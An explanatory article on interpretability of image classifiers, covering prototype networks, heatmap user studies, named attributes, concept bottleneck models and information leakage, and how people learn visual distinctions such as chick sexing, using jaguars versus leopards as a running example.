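You can find out what a prototype responds to by editing the picture and seeing whether the score changes. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues did this in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), using a ProtoPNet they had trained on the same 200 bird species. The model had 2,000 prototypes and an accuracy of 78.3%.

They made five altered versions of each photograph. One had shifted hues, one had weaker colours and one had lower contrast. They changed the shape in the fourth by bending the picture along a wave, and the texture in the fifth by applying a noise filter that smooths out fine plumage but keeps the bird's outline. They adjusted the strength of the edits so that all five changed the network's features by the same amount on average. Otherwise, a characteristic would look more important just because its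 edit was stronger.

The importance of hue for a match is then the similarity before the hue edit minus the similarity after it, at the same place in the picture. To describe a prototype as a whole, they averaged these differences over all 5,994 training pictures, giving more weight to pictures that matched the prototype well. The weighting matters because a photograph without a visible beak can't show whether a beak prototype depends on colour.

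Saturation and contrast usually had only a moderate effect. Hue, texture and shape varied much more, and for some prototypes one of them mattered a great deal. Several prototypes turned out to be misleading to look at:

- One showed webbed feet, and a person would probably take the shape to be the point. Hue mattered far more, and the closest matches from other species were birds with red feet, webbed or not.
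- Another showed a red eye, but hue had little importance. Birds with black eyes matched it well if they had dark and light stripes around the eye.
- A greenish patch from a Spotted Catbird matched a patch of a quite different colour because of the dotted pattern.
- Four prototypes of the white pelican looked much the same, yet one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

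The catbird example is similar to the problem of telling a jaguar from a leopard, and it is encouraging that the method picked out the pattern. The pelican example is more worrying because it shows that a person can't tell what a patch stands for by looking at it, even with several patches side by side.

Nobody knows the correct scores in advance, so Nauta and colleagues checked them by looking at which other birds matched each misleading prototype. The matches fitted the scores, which is good evidence for a few selected cases. Their general check is weaker because they report no significant difference between scores calculated on training and test pictures, but give very small p-values, which would normally mean that there was one. They also note that the edits may overlap, since a filter that removes texture can slightly alter shape.

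For a jaguar, the larger problem is that five characteristics are too few. Thick lines, dense spots and dots inside rings could all count as texture. If a user learns that texture produced most of the match and hue hardly mattered, they can rule out the green leaves, but they still don't know what to look for in the fur.

### When a heatmap helps and when it does not

If users know where to look, perhaps they can work out for themselves what matters in the patch. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this with attribution maps in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of the 723 who passed screening.

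Each participant saw pictures from one pair of categories. They studied five pictures along with a model's answers, then predicted the model's answers for seven new pictures, and did this three times with different pictures. A prediction was correct if it matched the model's answer, even when the model was wrong, so participants could do well only by learning how the model behaved. Six groups saw heatmaps while they studied, each from a different attribution method, but not during the test. A seventh group saw no heatmaps, and an eighth saw maps of eye-catching regions calculated without the model, in case any heatmap at all made people pay closer attention. Each group had about 30 people.

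The first pair was huskies and wolves, for which the researchers deliberately trained the model to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. The second was leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by outline. The third was kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which an ordinary ResNet-50 often confuses. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three sessions.

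| Pair | No heatmap | Least useful method | Most useful method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| Leaves of two plant families | 75.2% | 79.6% | 85.0% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 53.7% | 60.0% |

The best heatmaps helped a lot with the huskies, somewhat with the leaves and not at all with the foxes, where none of the differences was statistically significant. Grad-CAM, a popular method that produces smooth, blob-like maps, was the most useful for the huskies but had the lowest average for the foxes. The eye-catching maps gave no real benefit for any pair, so attention alone doesn't explain the gains for the huskies and leaves.

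Colin and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure. Erasing the highlighted pixels, the usual test of faithfulness, gave no sign that the fox heatmaps were less faithful. Across the other two pairs, the more faithful methods were if anything slightly less useful. The heatmaps' complexity, estimated from how well each one compresses as a JPEG file, didn't explain the failure either.

Similarity was a better predictor of how much the heatmaps helped. Colin and colleagues used a program that approximates human judgement to measure how alike the highlighted regions of the two categories looked. The more alike they were, the less the heatmaps helped, and the fox regions were very alike with every method. They explain this by the same distinction between *where* and *what* that Fel draws. If a heatmap highlights an animal's ear, the user still doesn't know whether the model responds to a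 pointed tip or a broad base. With snow and grass, knowing where is enough, because anyone can see that they differ.

This correlation needs some caution because it covers only three pairs of categories and may have another explanation. The researchers chose the foxes because the model got so many wrong, and its answers may have followed no rule simple enough for people to learn from fifteen pictures. Still, of the three pairs, the foxes are the most like jaguars and leopards, where a heatmap over the flank probably fails for the same reason.

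The two leaf families look alike overall, but the model seems to have told them apart by their veins or leaf edges. Heatmaps that pointed to these details helped people notice them. A heatmap sharp enough to mark the dots inside a jaguar's rosettes might help in the same way.

### Repairs that improve "where"

Several later prototype methods make it clearer which part of the animal a patch refers to. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that a single prototype can stand for two unrelated things. The paper illustrates this with clip art in which children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. A ProtoPNet could learn one prototype that matches both suns and dogs, since this is enough to get the labels right.

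PIP-Net therefore begins its training without labels. It receives two altered versions of the same picture that a person would still find similar, and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype. It then learns which prototypes count towards which class. Its feature map is also finer than ProtoPNet's, with 26 or 28 positions on each side instead of 7. Its most accurate version used 495 prototypes for the 200 bird species, about four of them for a typical answer, and was right 84.3% of the time.

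To check whether the prototypes made sense, the researchers measured how consistently the ten patches closest to each one contained the same body part. This measure, called purity, was 0.65 for PIP-Net and 0.46 for ProtoPNet when both used a ResNet. With a newer network, PIP-Net reached 0.93.

But purity measures whether a prototype's patches come from the same part of the body. A prototype whose ten nearest patches all show a cat's flank would get a perfect score, even if nobody could say why it matched jaguar flanks better than leopard flanks. PIP-Net also records only whether a prototype is present, not how many times it appears, so it has the same trouble with "fewer rosettes" as ProtoPNet.

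*Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021) divides each prototype into a grid of smaller parts, for instance three by three, which can shift to fit the animal's pose. This could show more precisely which bits of a head or flank correspond, but it doesn't explain why each part matches. YoursProtoP, the method in *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), has the same limit. It splits prototypes that mix different parts, such as one that matched both the heads and the wings of birds. Splitting ten of them raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without lowering accuracy. After a split, a user could tell whether a prototype matches heads or wings, but might still not know which feature of the head matters.

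### Repairs that begin to answer "what"

Showing several examples of a prototype helps readers narrow down what the examples have in common. In ProtoPNet, a prototype is a single point in the space of features. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces the point with a ball and gives every patch inside it the same similarity score, so the program can show any training patch in the ball as an equally good example.

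Seeing several examples of a prototype can correct a natural mistake. Male ruby-throated hummingbirds have a red throat and females don't, so when a ProtoPNet patch includes the throat, it is easy to assume that the prototype represents only that. With several examples, the prototype appeared to cover the grey head and the transition to the body as well.

Ma and colleagues also tested the method on people, with a task similar to one in HIVE, an earlier set of experiments on visual explanations. Participants saw the explanations for a model's two most probable classes, without the scores, and had to say which class the model had chosen. They were right 62.1% of the time when they saw several examples per prototype and 51.5% when they saw one. Guessing would give 50%, so a single patch barely helped them.

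Ten jaguar patches from different photographs would help the user rule out anything that varies between them, such as the light or the leaves. They wouldn't help the user tell apart features that nearly always occur together. If all ten patches have thick lines, dark rings and dots, the user can't tell which of the three produced the match.

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) separates colour from other visual features. One branch of the model receives a grey version of the picture and can use only shape, texture and brightness, while the other receives a very coarse version and uses only the colour at each position. The model multiplies the two results and shows the user grey patches next to a bar of the colours that matter. It also arranges the prototypes by body part, so a user can compare one species' head directly with another's.

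Shifting the hues in bird pictures cut PIP-Net's accuracy from 83.9% to 53.0%, although its patches had not shown users that it depended so heavily on colour. LucidPPN's accuracy fell from 81.9% to 71.7%, and its grey branch alone stayed at 80.3%. Most of these birds can evidently be recognised without colour, so PIP-Net did not have to depend on it so heavily. In a study with 60 people, those who saw LucidPPN's explanations identified the model's choice 67.9% of the time, against 60.0% for PIP-Net. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the study used only pictures that both models had classified correctly.

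LucidPPN can show which feature of a highlighted patch matters when that feature is colour. Jaguars and leopards both range from pale yellow to a deep gold or tan, so colour would seldom separate them. The features that would distinguish them, including the dots, the thickness of the lines and the shape of the head, all go through the grey branch. Pach and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet separate shape from texture in that branch.

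### Testing for the dots

Unlike the general repairs, a more specific edit could test whether the dots matter. Someone could paint them out of the photograph, making a simple counterfactual image, and run the model again. Suppose that this raises the squared distance to the jaguar prototype from 0.5 to 0.8 and leaves the squared distance to the leopard prototype at 0.6. The similarity to the jaguar drops from 1.10 to 0.81, below the leopard's 0.98, and the answer changes. To check that removing the dots caused the change, and not the retouching itself, they should also paint out marks of the same size elsewhere on the coat, which should have much less effect.

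If the result holds across many photographs, the program could print "dots inside the rosettes" beneath the patch, and a tourist could check the explanation against the animal. The test requires someone to think of the dots first, as zoologists already have for jaguars. But Ma and colleagues point out that a mammogram-reading model may respond to a type of breast tissue that is hard to describe and has no name.

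## Describing mugs and birds with named attributes

Few visual differences are as easy to name as "dots inside the rosettes". Even with ordinary household objects, people often see a difference they can't name.

Ramanathan, Kalia and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem while building *PACO*, a collection of pictures of 75 kinds of everyday object with labels for their parts and attributes. To decide which attributes to label, they showed annotators pairs of objects of the same kind, such as a green mug and a red one. The annotators noted differences in colour, shape, material, patterns or markings, and reflectance, here meaning how see-through the object is. They wrote down the name of each difference, or tried to explain it in their own words if it had no name. Three annotators compared each pair, and there were 106 pairs for each kind of object.

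More than half of the shape differences involved something the annotators couldn't name, and they reported that these differences were very difficult to describe. Ramanathan and colleagues therefore left shape out of their list.

The final list has 29 colours, 13 materials, 10 patterns and markings and 3 levels of reflectance. These 55 attributes were enough to distinguish 98% of the pairs, because people only need to name one difference between two objects to tell them apart. Colour was the most useful type of attribute and separated at least 75% of the pairs. The 98% may be slightly optimistic, since the researchers seem to have chosen the attributes using the same pairs.

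Named attributes may distinguish categories less well than individual objects. Colour can distinguish two particular mugs, but mugs in general come in many colours. PACO has separate categories for cups and mugs, yet "white, plain, ceramic, opaque" describes many of both, and both have a handle, a rim and a base in their lists of parts. Cups and mugs probably differ mostly in shape, which is what the annotators most often lacked words for.

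### What a name is worth

Nameability is how easily and consistently people can put a visible property into words. Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, measure it by the probability that two randomly chosen answers give the property the same name. If there are N answers, and the different names occur n₁, n₂ and so on times, this probability is

D = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)]

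Suppose six people call a colour "red" and four call it "pink". D is then (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or 0.47. If the other four each use a different word, D falls to 0.33, although "red" is just as popular.

Zettersten and Lupyan applied this measure to nearly three million answers from an online colour survey. For one strong blue, 80% of the answers were "blue", and D was 0.67. For a dull yellow, the most common answer, "mustard", made up only 7% of the total, and D was 0.06.

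They then tested whether names help people learn categories. Participants sorted discs with three coloured slices into two boxes and were told after each attempt whether they were right. The colour of one slice always indicated the correct box. People who saw easily named colours sorted 84.0% of the discs correctly, compared with 67.7% for people who saw hard-to-name colours. In a second experiment, the two decisive colours in the easily named set were harder to tell apart, by a standard measure of colour distance, than those in the other set. People who saw the easily named set still sorted more discs correctly, 82.7% compared with 75.0%. Across both experiments, 18 of the 100 participants were still doing poorly at the end, and 16 of them had the hard-to-name colours.

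Three experiments with shapes also found that people learned categories better when the features were easier to name. One used the same shapes in both conditions but rotated them, so the advantage is hard to attribute to the complexity of the outlines. *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023) also found the effect in children aged four to six, although it was weaker than in adults. Children who knew more of the difficult colour words did better with those colours.

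A name therefore makes a visual rule easier to find, perhaps because "it's the red ones" is easier to guess and test than "it's the pinkish-purplish ones". But people without good names still scored clearly above the 50% expected from guessing, so they could learn some of what they struggled to describe.

People can use the same word for different visual properties. In *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd* (2015), Kovashka and Grauman looked for these differences in the labels that different people gave to the same pictures. An "open" shoe, for instance, may be open at the toe, the heel or both. An explanation that cites "open" will mislead a user who has a different meaning in mind.

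*Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes* (Parikh and Grauman, 2011) describes a system designed to find attributes that people can name. The system looks for a property of the image features that would separate categories it still confuses, shows people pictures with more or less of this property, and prompts them to name it. It also learns which sorts of property tend to get names, and proposes those first. The resulting vocabulary is useful and understandable, but it leaves out any distinction without a name, even one that separates the categories well.

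### Classifying birds from a list

Concept bottleneck models rely most heavily on named attributes, because they are meant to classify a picture using only its attribute scores. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), a network g turns a picture x into a list of attribute scores, c = g(x). A second, usually much simpler part, f, turns the scores into a class, f(c). For birds, f is a weighted sum, so a high score for "red wing" raises the totals of some species and lowers those of others.

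The birds come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, which the prototype methods also used. Koh and colleagues kept 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colours and beak shapes, and compared several ways of training f and g. When f was trained on the true attributes and g was trained separately to predict them, the combination identified 76.0% of the birds. This rose to 80.1% when both were trained together, so that mistakes about the species could also change the attribute scores. An ordinary network without attributes reached 82.5%.

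A user can read the list and correct it. If the model gives a low score to "red wing" but the user can see that the wing is red, the user can raise the score and f will calculate a new answer. In simulations, such corrections improved accuracy substantially, especially for models whose f had learned from true attributes. The list is also clearly easier to verify than a heatmap, because the user can compare each line with the bird.

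The attributes can also make a model less dependent on the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then mixed up the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network correctly identified 37.3% of the birds, and the jointly trained bottleneck model 51.8%. Koh and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck model did better because several species share each attribute, so it appears against many backgrounds during training.

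### Two classes with the same attributes

A model that used only true attribute values would be unable to distinguish two animals with the same values. Suppose the attributes are "spotted", "tawny" and "four-legged". A typical jaguar and a typical leopard both have the values (1, 1, 1), so f gives the same output for both. If that output is "jaguar", the model mislabels every leopard with those values.

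Making f larger, training it more, or having it guess doesn't help. If f outputs "jaguar" with probability p and the two cats are equally common, it is right with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ for any p.

Attributes that only tend to differ between classes raise the limit a little. If "stocky" is true in 60% of the jaguar photographs and 40% of the leopard photographs, the best possible f outputs "jaguar" when the cat is stocky and "leopard" when it isn't, and is right 60% of the time. In general, the best f outputs the most common class for each combination of attributes.

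Even a short list of attributes can distinguish many classes. Eight yes-or-no attributes have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own. But the list must include the attributes that separate the most easily confused classes, and those attributes must be visible in the photograph.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls a list of attributes complete if the picture adds almost no information about the class once those attributes are known. He argues that real lists are usually incomplete because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every attribute a task will need.

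### What a score of 0.97 can hide

Bottleneck models often get past this limit because g outputs a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The exact score can carry information that the attribute's name does not convey, an effect called leakage.

Suppose that g gives "spotted" a score of 0.97 for jaguars and 0.93 for leopards. A reader will take both scores to mean that the animal has spots. But f can multiply each score by 100, subtract 95 and convert the result into a probability with the logistic function. The jaguar's result is 2, which becomes an 88% probability of "jaguar", and the leopard's is −2, which becomes 12%. The model now separates the cats using an attribute that they share. Rounding both scores to 1 removes the difference, so f can no longer separate the cats.

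Espinosa Zarlenga describes this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If jaguars and leopards are equally common and all of them have spots, the true answer to "is it spotted?" gives zero bits of information about which cat it is. The two scores reveal the cat completely, which is one bit. A score leaks information about the class when it reveals more about the class than the true attribute would. It can also leak information about other attributes, for instance if the "spotted" score is slightly higher for animals with short tails.

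*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) defines a separate measure for each of these two forms. Such measures are hard to check on photographs because nobody knows how much leakage there should be. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) therefore uses artificial data, in which the class depends on the true attributes plus a leakage term that the researchers can adjust.

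Rounding the scores does not always solve the problem, because a plain yes can also mislead. Koh and colleagues replaced their noisy attribute labels with the majority label for each species. If most crow photographs were labelled "black wings", every crow photograph got that label, even one in which the wings were out of sight. A network trained on these labels can recognise the species from any visual cue and then fill in the standard attributes for that species. Its attribute scores could all be correct even if none were based on the part of the bird named in the attribute.

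### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) first trained classifiers on only the attributes that annotators had marked for each individual photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, which is more than the 22% that Hendricks and colleagues got from people's sentences about the same birds, but only about half of what concept bottleneck models achieve.

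A model that reports only what it detects in each photograph might exceed 37.5%, because a single online worker annotated each photograph and sometimes made mistakes, and a network may detect gradations that a yes-or-no mark leaves out. But the majority-vote labels agree with the marks for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so a model that reproduces 95% of the majority-vote labels must be inferring many of them from the species.

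To look for leakage more directly, Saralajew and colleagues trained probes to recover the species from a finished model's attribute scores, first unrounded and then rounded. They tested an ordinary bottleneck model and a concept embedding model, a popular variant that also keeps a list of unnamed numbers for each attribute score and uses those numbers to choose the class. Both models were trained on the marks for individual photographs.

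| Model | Species right, model's own answer | From its attribute scores | From its rounded scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary bottleneck model | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding model | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The concept embedding model's attribute scores account for much less than its full accuracy. A probe that could use the unnamed numbers recovered all of it, so those numbers held the missing information. A user who reads only the scores therefore can't reconstruct how the model reached its answer. The ordinary model's scores are nearly enough to account for its accuracy, but even after rounding they contain more information about the species than the annotators' marks do.

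The next experiment shows where some of the extra information comes from. Saralajew and colleagues trained models on the majority-vote labels, with each feature able to depend only on a small square of the picture, and again measured how well a probe could recover the species from the attribute scores.

| Area that a feature can draw on | Attributes right | Species recovered from the scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
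| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the drop from 72% to 43% probably came from removing information that had leaked into the scores from elsewhere in the picture. Some of it may have other causes because, as the researchers point out, changing the network alters more than the size of the squares. Very small squares also miss things that a person would legitimately use, such as the shape of a wing. Training the 33-pixel model on the species and the attributes together raised the recovered accuracy from 43% to 55% but cut its attribute accuracy from 90% to 71%, evidently because training for the right species made the scores less faithful to the attributes they were named after.

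Limiting each score to a small square of the image didn't ensure that it measured the attribute it was named after. Saralajew and colleagues could trace each score to the square that produced it. When they trained the model on majority-vote labels, scores for head attributes came from a square near the head 80% of the time, but scores for body attributes came from one near the body only 18% of the time. The model was mostly using the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail, because the head is a good guide to the species. Training on the labels for individual photographs made the results more balanced, at 59% for the head and 46% for the body. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) had already hinted at the problem with heatmaps that covered the whole bird for attributes such as leg colour.

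They also blurred the part of the bird that an attribute refers to. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the attribute's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.017 for blurring a random patch. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, with little sign of it in the scores.

If the "curved beak" score in such a model has come to stand for a group of species, f has learned to treat it that way, and a person who corrects the score after looking carefully at the beak won't get the intended effect.

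### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the usual response to such findings, removing as much leakage as possible, is a mistake. When the list of attributes is incomplete, a model without leakage has to be inaccurate, and few people will use it. He proposes allowing what he calls benign leakage, where the model may carry extra information about the class as long as it keeps this separate from the part that changes when a user corrects an attribute.

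One experiment used the CUB bird dataset with only 22 attributes. It compared a bottleneck model with very little leakage to a leaky model that had 500 additional unnamed numbers. The leaky model was also rewarded during training for finding the right species after its attribute values had been replaced by the true ones, which teaches the part that predicts species from attributes to use corrections. The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds, and the low-leakage model identified 47.6%. The two predicted the attributes about equally well, and the leaky model still improved when a user corrected its attribute values. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for a species, compared with 4.5 for two low-leakage models trained from different starting points.

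This is good evidence that a leaky model can respond sensibly to corrections, but weaker evidence that the attributes explain its answers. The weights on the 500 unnamed numbers are rarely among the five largest, but many small weights can add up. The extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must have come largely from information that the 22 named attributes don't express. That information is likely to matter most for species that those attributes fail to separate, where a user most needs an explanation.

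Espinosa Zarlenga responds that partial explanations are still useful, and that a model without leakage couldn't explain the remaining differences either. Both points are true, but the two models fail differently. Given an image of a jaguar, the model without leakage would give "jaguar" and "leopard" the same probability, and the user would see that the listed attributes don't settle the question. The leaky model might answer "jaguar" with 95% confidence and list "spotted" and "tawny" as reasons. To avoid misleading people, it would have to display how much of the score came from unnamed numbers.

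### Lists from a language model, and lists of random words

Marking 112 attributes in thousands of photographs is slow, so many newer systems have a language model list the attributes and a network such as CLIP score how well each one fits the picture. The list may well include phrases that describe no visible feature, such as "is for entertainment" for a television. CLIP scores these phrases too, but the score may depend on another object in the picture, such as a sofa opposite the screen.

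Two results from 2023 suggest that the phrases matter less than they appear to. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan et al., 2023), the source of the "fur coat" example, found that random words did almost as well as large sets of attributes from a language model on eight collections of pictures. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth and colleagues (2023) replaced a language model's descriptions of each class with random words and strings of characters, and CLIP's accuracy improved by about as much. They kept the class name in the text, which probably helps explain why the rest could be nonsense.

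A little algebra shows how the results of Yan and colleagues can arise. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, z, and a phrase into a list of the same length. It scores the pair by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products. If z has only two numbers, a and b, and the lists for "Tuesday" and "gravel" are (2, 1) and (1, −1), the scores are 2a + b and a − b. Adding them gives 3a, so the classifier can use the scores for two irrelevant words to work out a and then b, which are all that CLIP recorded about the picture.

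A real z has hundreds of numbers, but the same thing works if there are as many phrases as numbers and no phrase's list is a weighted sum of the others. A classifier that uses weighted sums of the scores can then do anything it could have done with z directly. Leakage is complete, so high accuracy is not evidence that the words describe what the classifier relies on.

Yan and colleagues responded by searching for much shorter lists. On CUB, they got close to the accuracy of about 10,000 attributes with only 32. The shorter list is far easier to read, but it doesn't rule out leakage, because 32 finely graded scores can still hold a lot of information about the 200 species. A useful check on any such list would be to replace its attributes with an equal number of random words and measure the loss of accuracy.

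### Names for what the network already uses

Researchers can look for names that fit the features of an existing network instead of forcing a classifier to use a list of names. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* with a method called Language-Anchored Decomposition.

For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. The program removes the name of the class and near-duplicates. It then draws a small red circle at each point of a grid on the picture, usually seven by seven, and has CLIP measure how well each phrase fits each version. This produces a table S, with a row for every position and a column for every phrase. A second table, A, contains the activity of the classifier at the same positions. The program looks for a table W, with no negative numbers, that makes

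A ≈ S × Wᵀ

Each column of W is a pattern of activity in the classifier that goes with one phrase. Given a new picture, the program keeps W fixed and calculates how much of each pattern it needs to reproduce the classifier's activity. The user sees the phrases with the largest contributions, each with its own heatmap. The classifier doesn't change, so its accuracy stays the same.

Akash and colleagues tested the patterns on 500 ImageNet categories by adding the most important ones back step by step, and by removing them. Higher scores mean that the patterns matter more to the classifier's answer. When they added patterns, the method scored 0.973, against 0.952 for FACE, which finds patterns without names. When they removed patterns, FACE scored higher, at 0.939 against 0.902. Akash and colleagues explain that FACE can pick up anything that affects the decision, including patterns nobody could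 interpret. If so, the difference in the removal test roughly indicates how much the names leave out, and it is fairly small.

The computing time is modest. Finding the phrases takes about 15 seconds per class and fitting W takes 0.03 seconds, although CLIP also has to process about 49 versions of every picture used in the fitting.

These tests show that a pattern affects the answer, but not that its name describes it. There is some evidence that the phrases help, because the removal score fell from 0.902 to 0.507 when the program was free to choose S for itself. But this comparison doesn't separate the meaning of the phrases from the benefit of having some fixed and varied set of maps. Random phrases would be a good control here too. Similar categories pose a further problem, because the language model writes each list for one class at a time and the prompt doesn't ask for contrasts with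 other classes. A user could easily see "spotted coat" listed for both jaguar and leopard, attached to a different pattern in each.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) works in the opposite order. It first extracts patterns from the network's own image features, then has a model that handles both pictures and text summarise each pattern in words and score the result. The program selects some of these attributes and rebuilds a picture's features from a small number of them before classifying the picture. The list is therefore less likely to omit something the network relies on. The method resembles Parikh and Grauman's system, except that a model supplies the names instead of people. Their annotators could reply that a property had no name, but a model asked to summarise a set of pictures will tend to produce a phrase even when no good one exists.

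### Would more words be enough?

Arguably, all these difficulties come from lists that are too short or badly chosen. PACO's annotators could name some difference between the objects in nearly every pair, and zoologists have a phrase for the jaguar's rosettes. In experiments by Akash and colleagues, the removal score rose from 0.860 with 10 phrases per class to 0.902 with 25 and 0.953 with 50, but barely rose further with 100. When no word exists, someone can coin one, as researchers have tried to do for ideas in chess.

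A longer list makes an explanation harder to use, though. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) note in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that existing methods use hundreds or even thousands of attributes. They concluded from studies with people that explanations become much less useful beyond 32. They also found that attributes are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. If a network recognises bedrooms more reliably than lamps, it is doubtful that it uses lamps to recognise bedrooms.

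The limit of 32 may matter less when the question is narrow. A tourist who wants to know why a cat is a jaguar and not a leopard needs only one or two attributes. But those attributes have to distinguish the two animals, and the network has to connect each attribute's name with what the attribute looks like.

Jeon, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Addressing*, tested that connection. They generated 23,040 pictures by combining 8 shapes, 12 hues and 10 surface patterns with varying backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. They measured how well seven networks of CLIP's general type could find, for example, all the dotted objects. For shapes, hues and patterns alike, queries made from words were less reliable than queries made from example pictures. The networks' image features separated the dotted objects from the others quite well, but a query made from the word "dotted" was a poor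 way to pick them out.

Adding words to the query did not help with patterns. When Jeon and colleagues combined each pattern term with two alternatives, the average precision, which is 1 when all the right pictures come first, fell from 0.635 to 0.512 in the network they examined most closely. Rephrasing the query made some difference but didn't close the gap either. Adjusting the word with pictures did help. They averaged the features of example pictures with dots, subtracted the average for the other patterns, and moved the query in the resulting direction. Average precision for patterns then rose to 0.878.

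The test used only three words per pattern, and these were synonyms rather than new distinctions, so it doesn't rule out that some other list of words would be enough. It also tested how well networks use words, not how well people do. But the words worked much less well than the pictures, even though all the patterns had ordinary names, such as "striped" and "speckled". A property like the outline of a mug or the build of a jaguar may not have a name, so explaining it would depend more on example pictures.

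## Teaching people to tell butterflies, black holes and chicks apart

If words don't reliably convey a visual difference, pictures might teach it instead. Chick sexing is an old test case. Egg producers want to remove male chicks within hours of hatching, before paying to feed them, but the comb that distinguishes a rooster appears only after a month. Professional chick sexers therefore look at a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's vent. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each one for about half a second.

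Many chick sexers can't explain how they tell the sexes apart. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes one who remembered seeing "nothing there" on a chick but knowing it was a cockerel. The skill is said to take years of practice, and it looks like a good example of a visible difference that nobody can put into words.

### One minute of instruction

The psychologist Irving Biederman had studied published pictures of the bump on and off for almost twenty years without finding how males and females differed. He and Margaret Shiffrar then interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

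Biederman and Shiffrar (1987, *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*) then showed 18 of these pictures, half of them of males, to 36 people from two universities who had no experience of the task. Everyone sorted the pictures without feedback. The people at one university then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained how to find the bump. The sheet compared the male's bump to a ball or a watermelon and the female's to an upside-down pine tree, and included two sketches of each sex. The people at the other university received no instruction. Both groups then sorted the same pictures again in a different order.

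| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices without instruction | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | – |

The novices didn't become better chick sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from articles on rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can squeeze the bump to see its shape more clearly. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the novices' accuracy and the professionals' rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 after it. The instructed novices mostly failed on the same pictures as the professionals, as one would expect if both groups relied on the shape of the bump.

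The sheet conveyed the main rule, but probably not everything that professionals know. The five sexers estimated that they needed 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, and between two and six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. They spent much of the later period learning very rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that sexers recognise these types by matching them to remembered examples, because their convex or concave shape is hard to see. The trainees in the study also never had to handle a chick.

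Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a difference is indescribable just because experts can't describe it. Horsey argues that people often rely on specific cues without noticing. In reading experiments, for example, people asked to decide whether a word named a flower often wrongly accepted "rows", evidently because they had converted the letters into sounds, although most readers feel they recognise words at a glance. During the Second World War, Britain's best aircraft spotters couldn't explain their skill either, and the training centres had to develop their methods partly by trial and error.

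Some differences are also easier to teach than others. A convex bump looks convex from almost any angle, but apparent length and curvature change with the viewpoint, and people judge them slowly and inaccurately. Biederman and Shiffrar therefore recommend teaching differences that look the same from almost any angle, wherever they exist. By that standard, it is better to teach people to tell a jaguar from a leopard by the dots inside its rosettes than by its shorter tail.

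### Swapping parts of two birds

Finding the rule for telling chicks apart took an expert and two psychologists. A computer might do some of this work by making counterfactual images, which are edited to show what would have to change for a picture to count as another class.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) makes the edit by combining two photographs. Suppose a network labels one bird a crested auklet and another a red-faced cormorant. As in ProtoPNet, the network's last feature map has 49 positions, each with its own list of numbers. The program replaces the numbers at one position in the auklet's map with those from one position in the cormorant's, and the rest of the network calculates new scores. It tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible swaps and keeps the one that most increases the score for "cormorant". It then adds the next best swap, and so on,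 until the network's answer changes. For similar species this took 5.3 swaps on average.

The user sees both photographs, each with a box around the region in the best swap, here the beak. A heatmap on the auklet would also mark the beak, but it wouldn't show what a cormorant has there instead. Each swap tests the classifier itself, so the explanation is faithful in an important respect. But the paired boxes don't always make sense to a person. They marked the same body part on both birds only 20% of the time, and one swap replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs.

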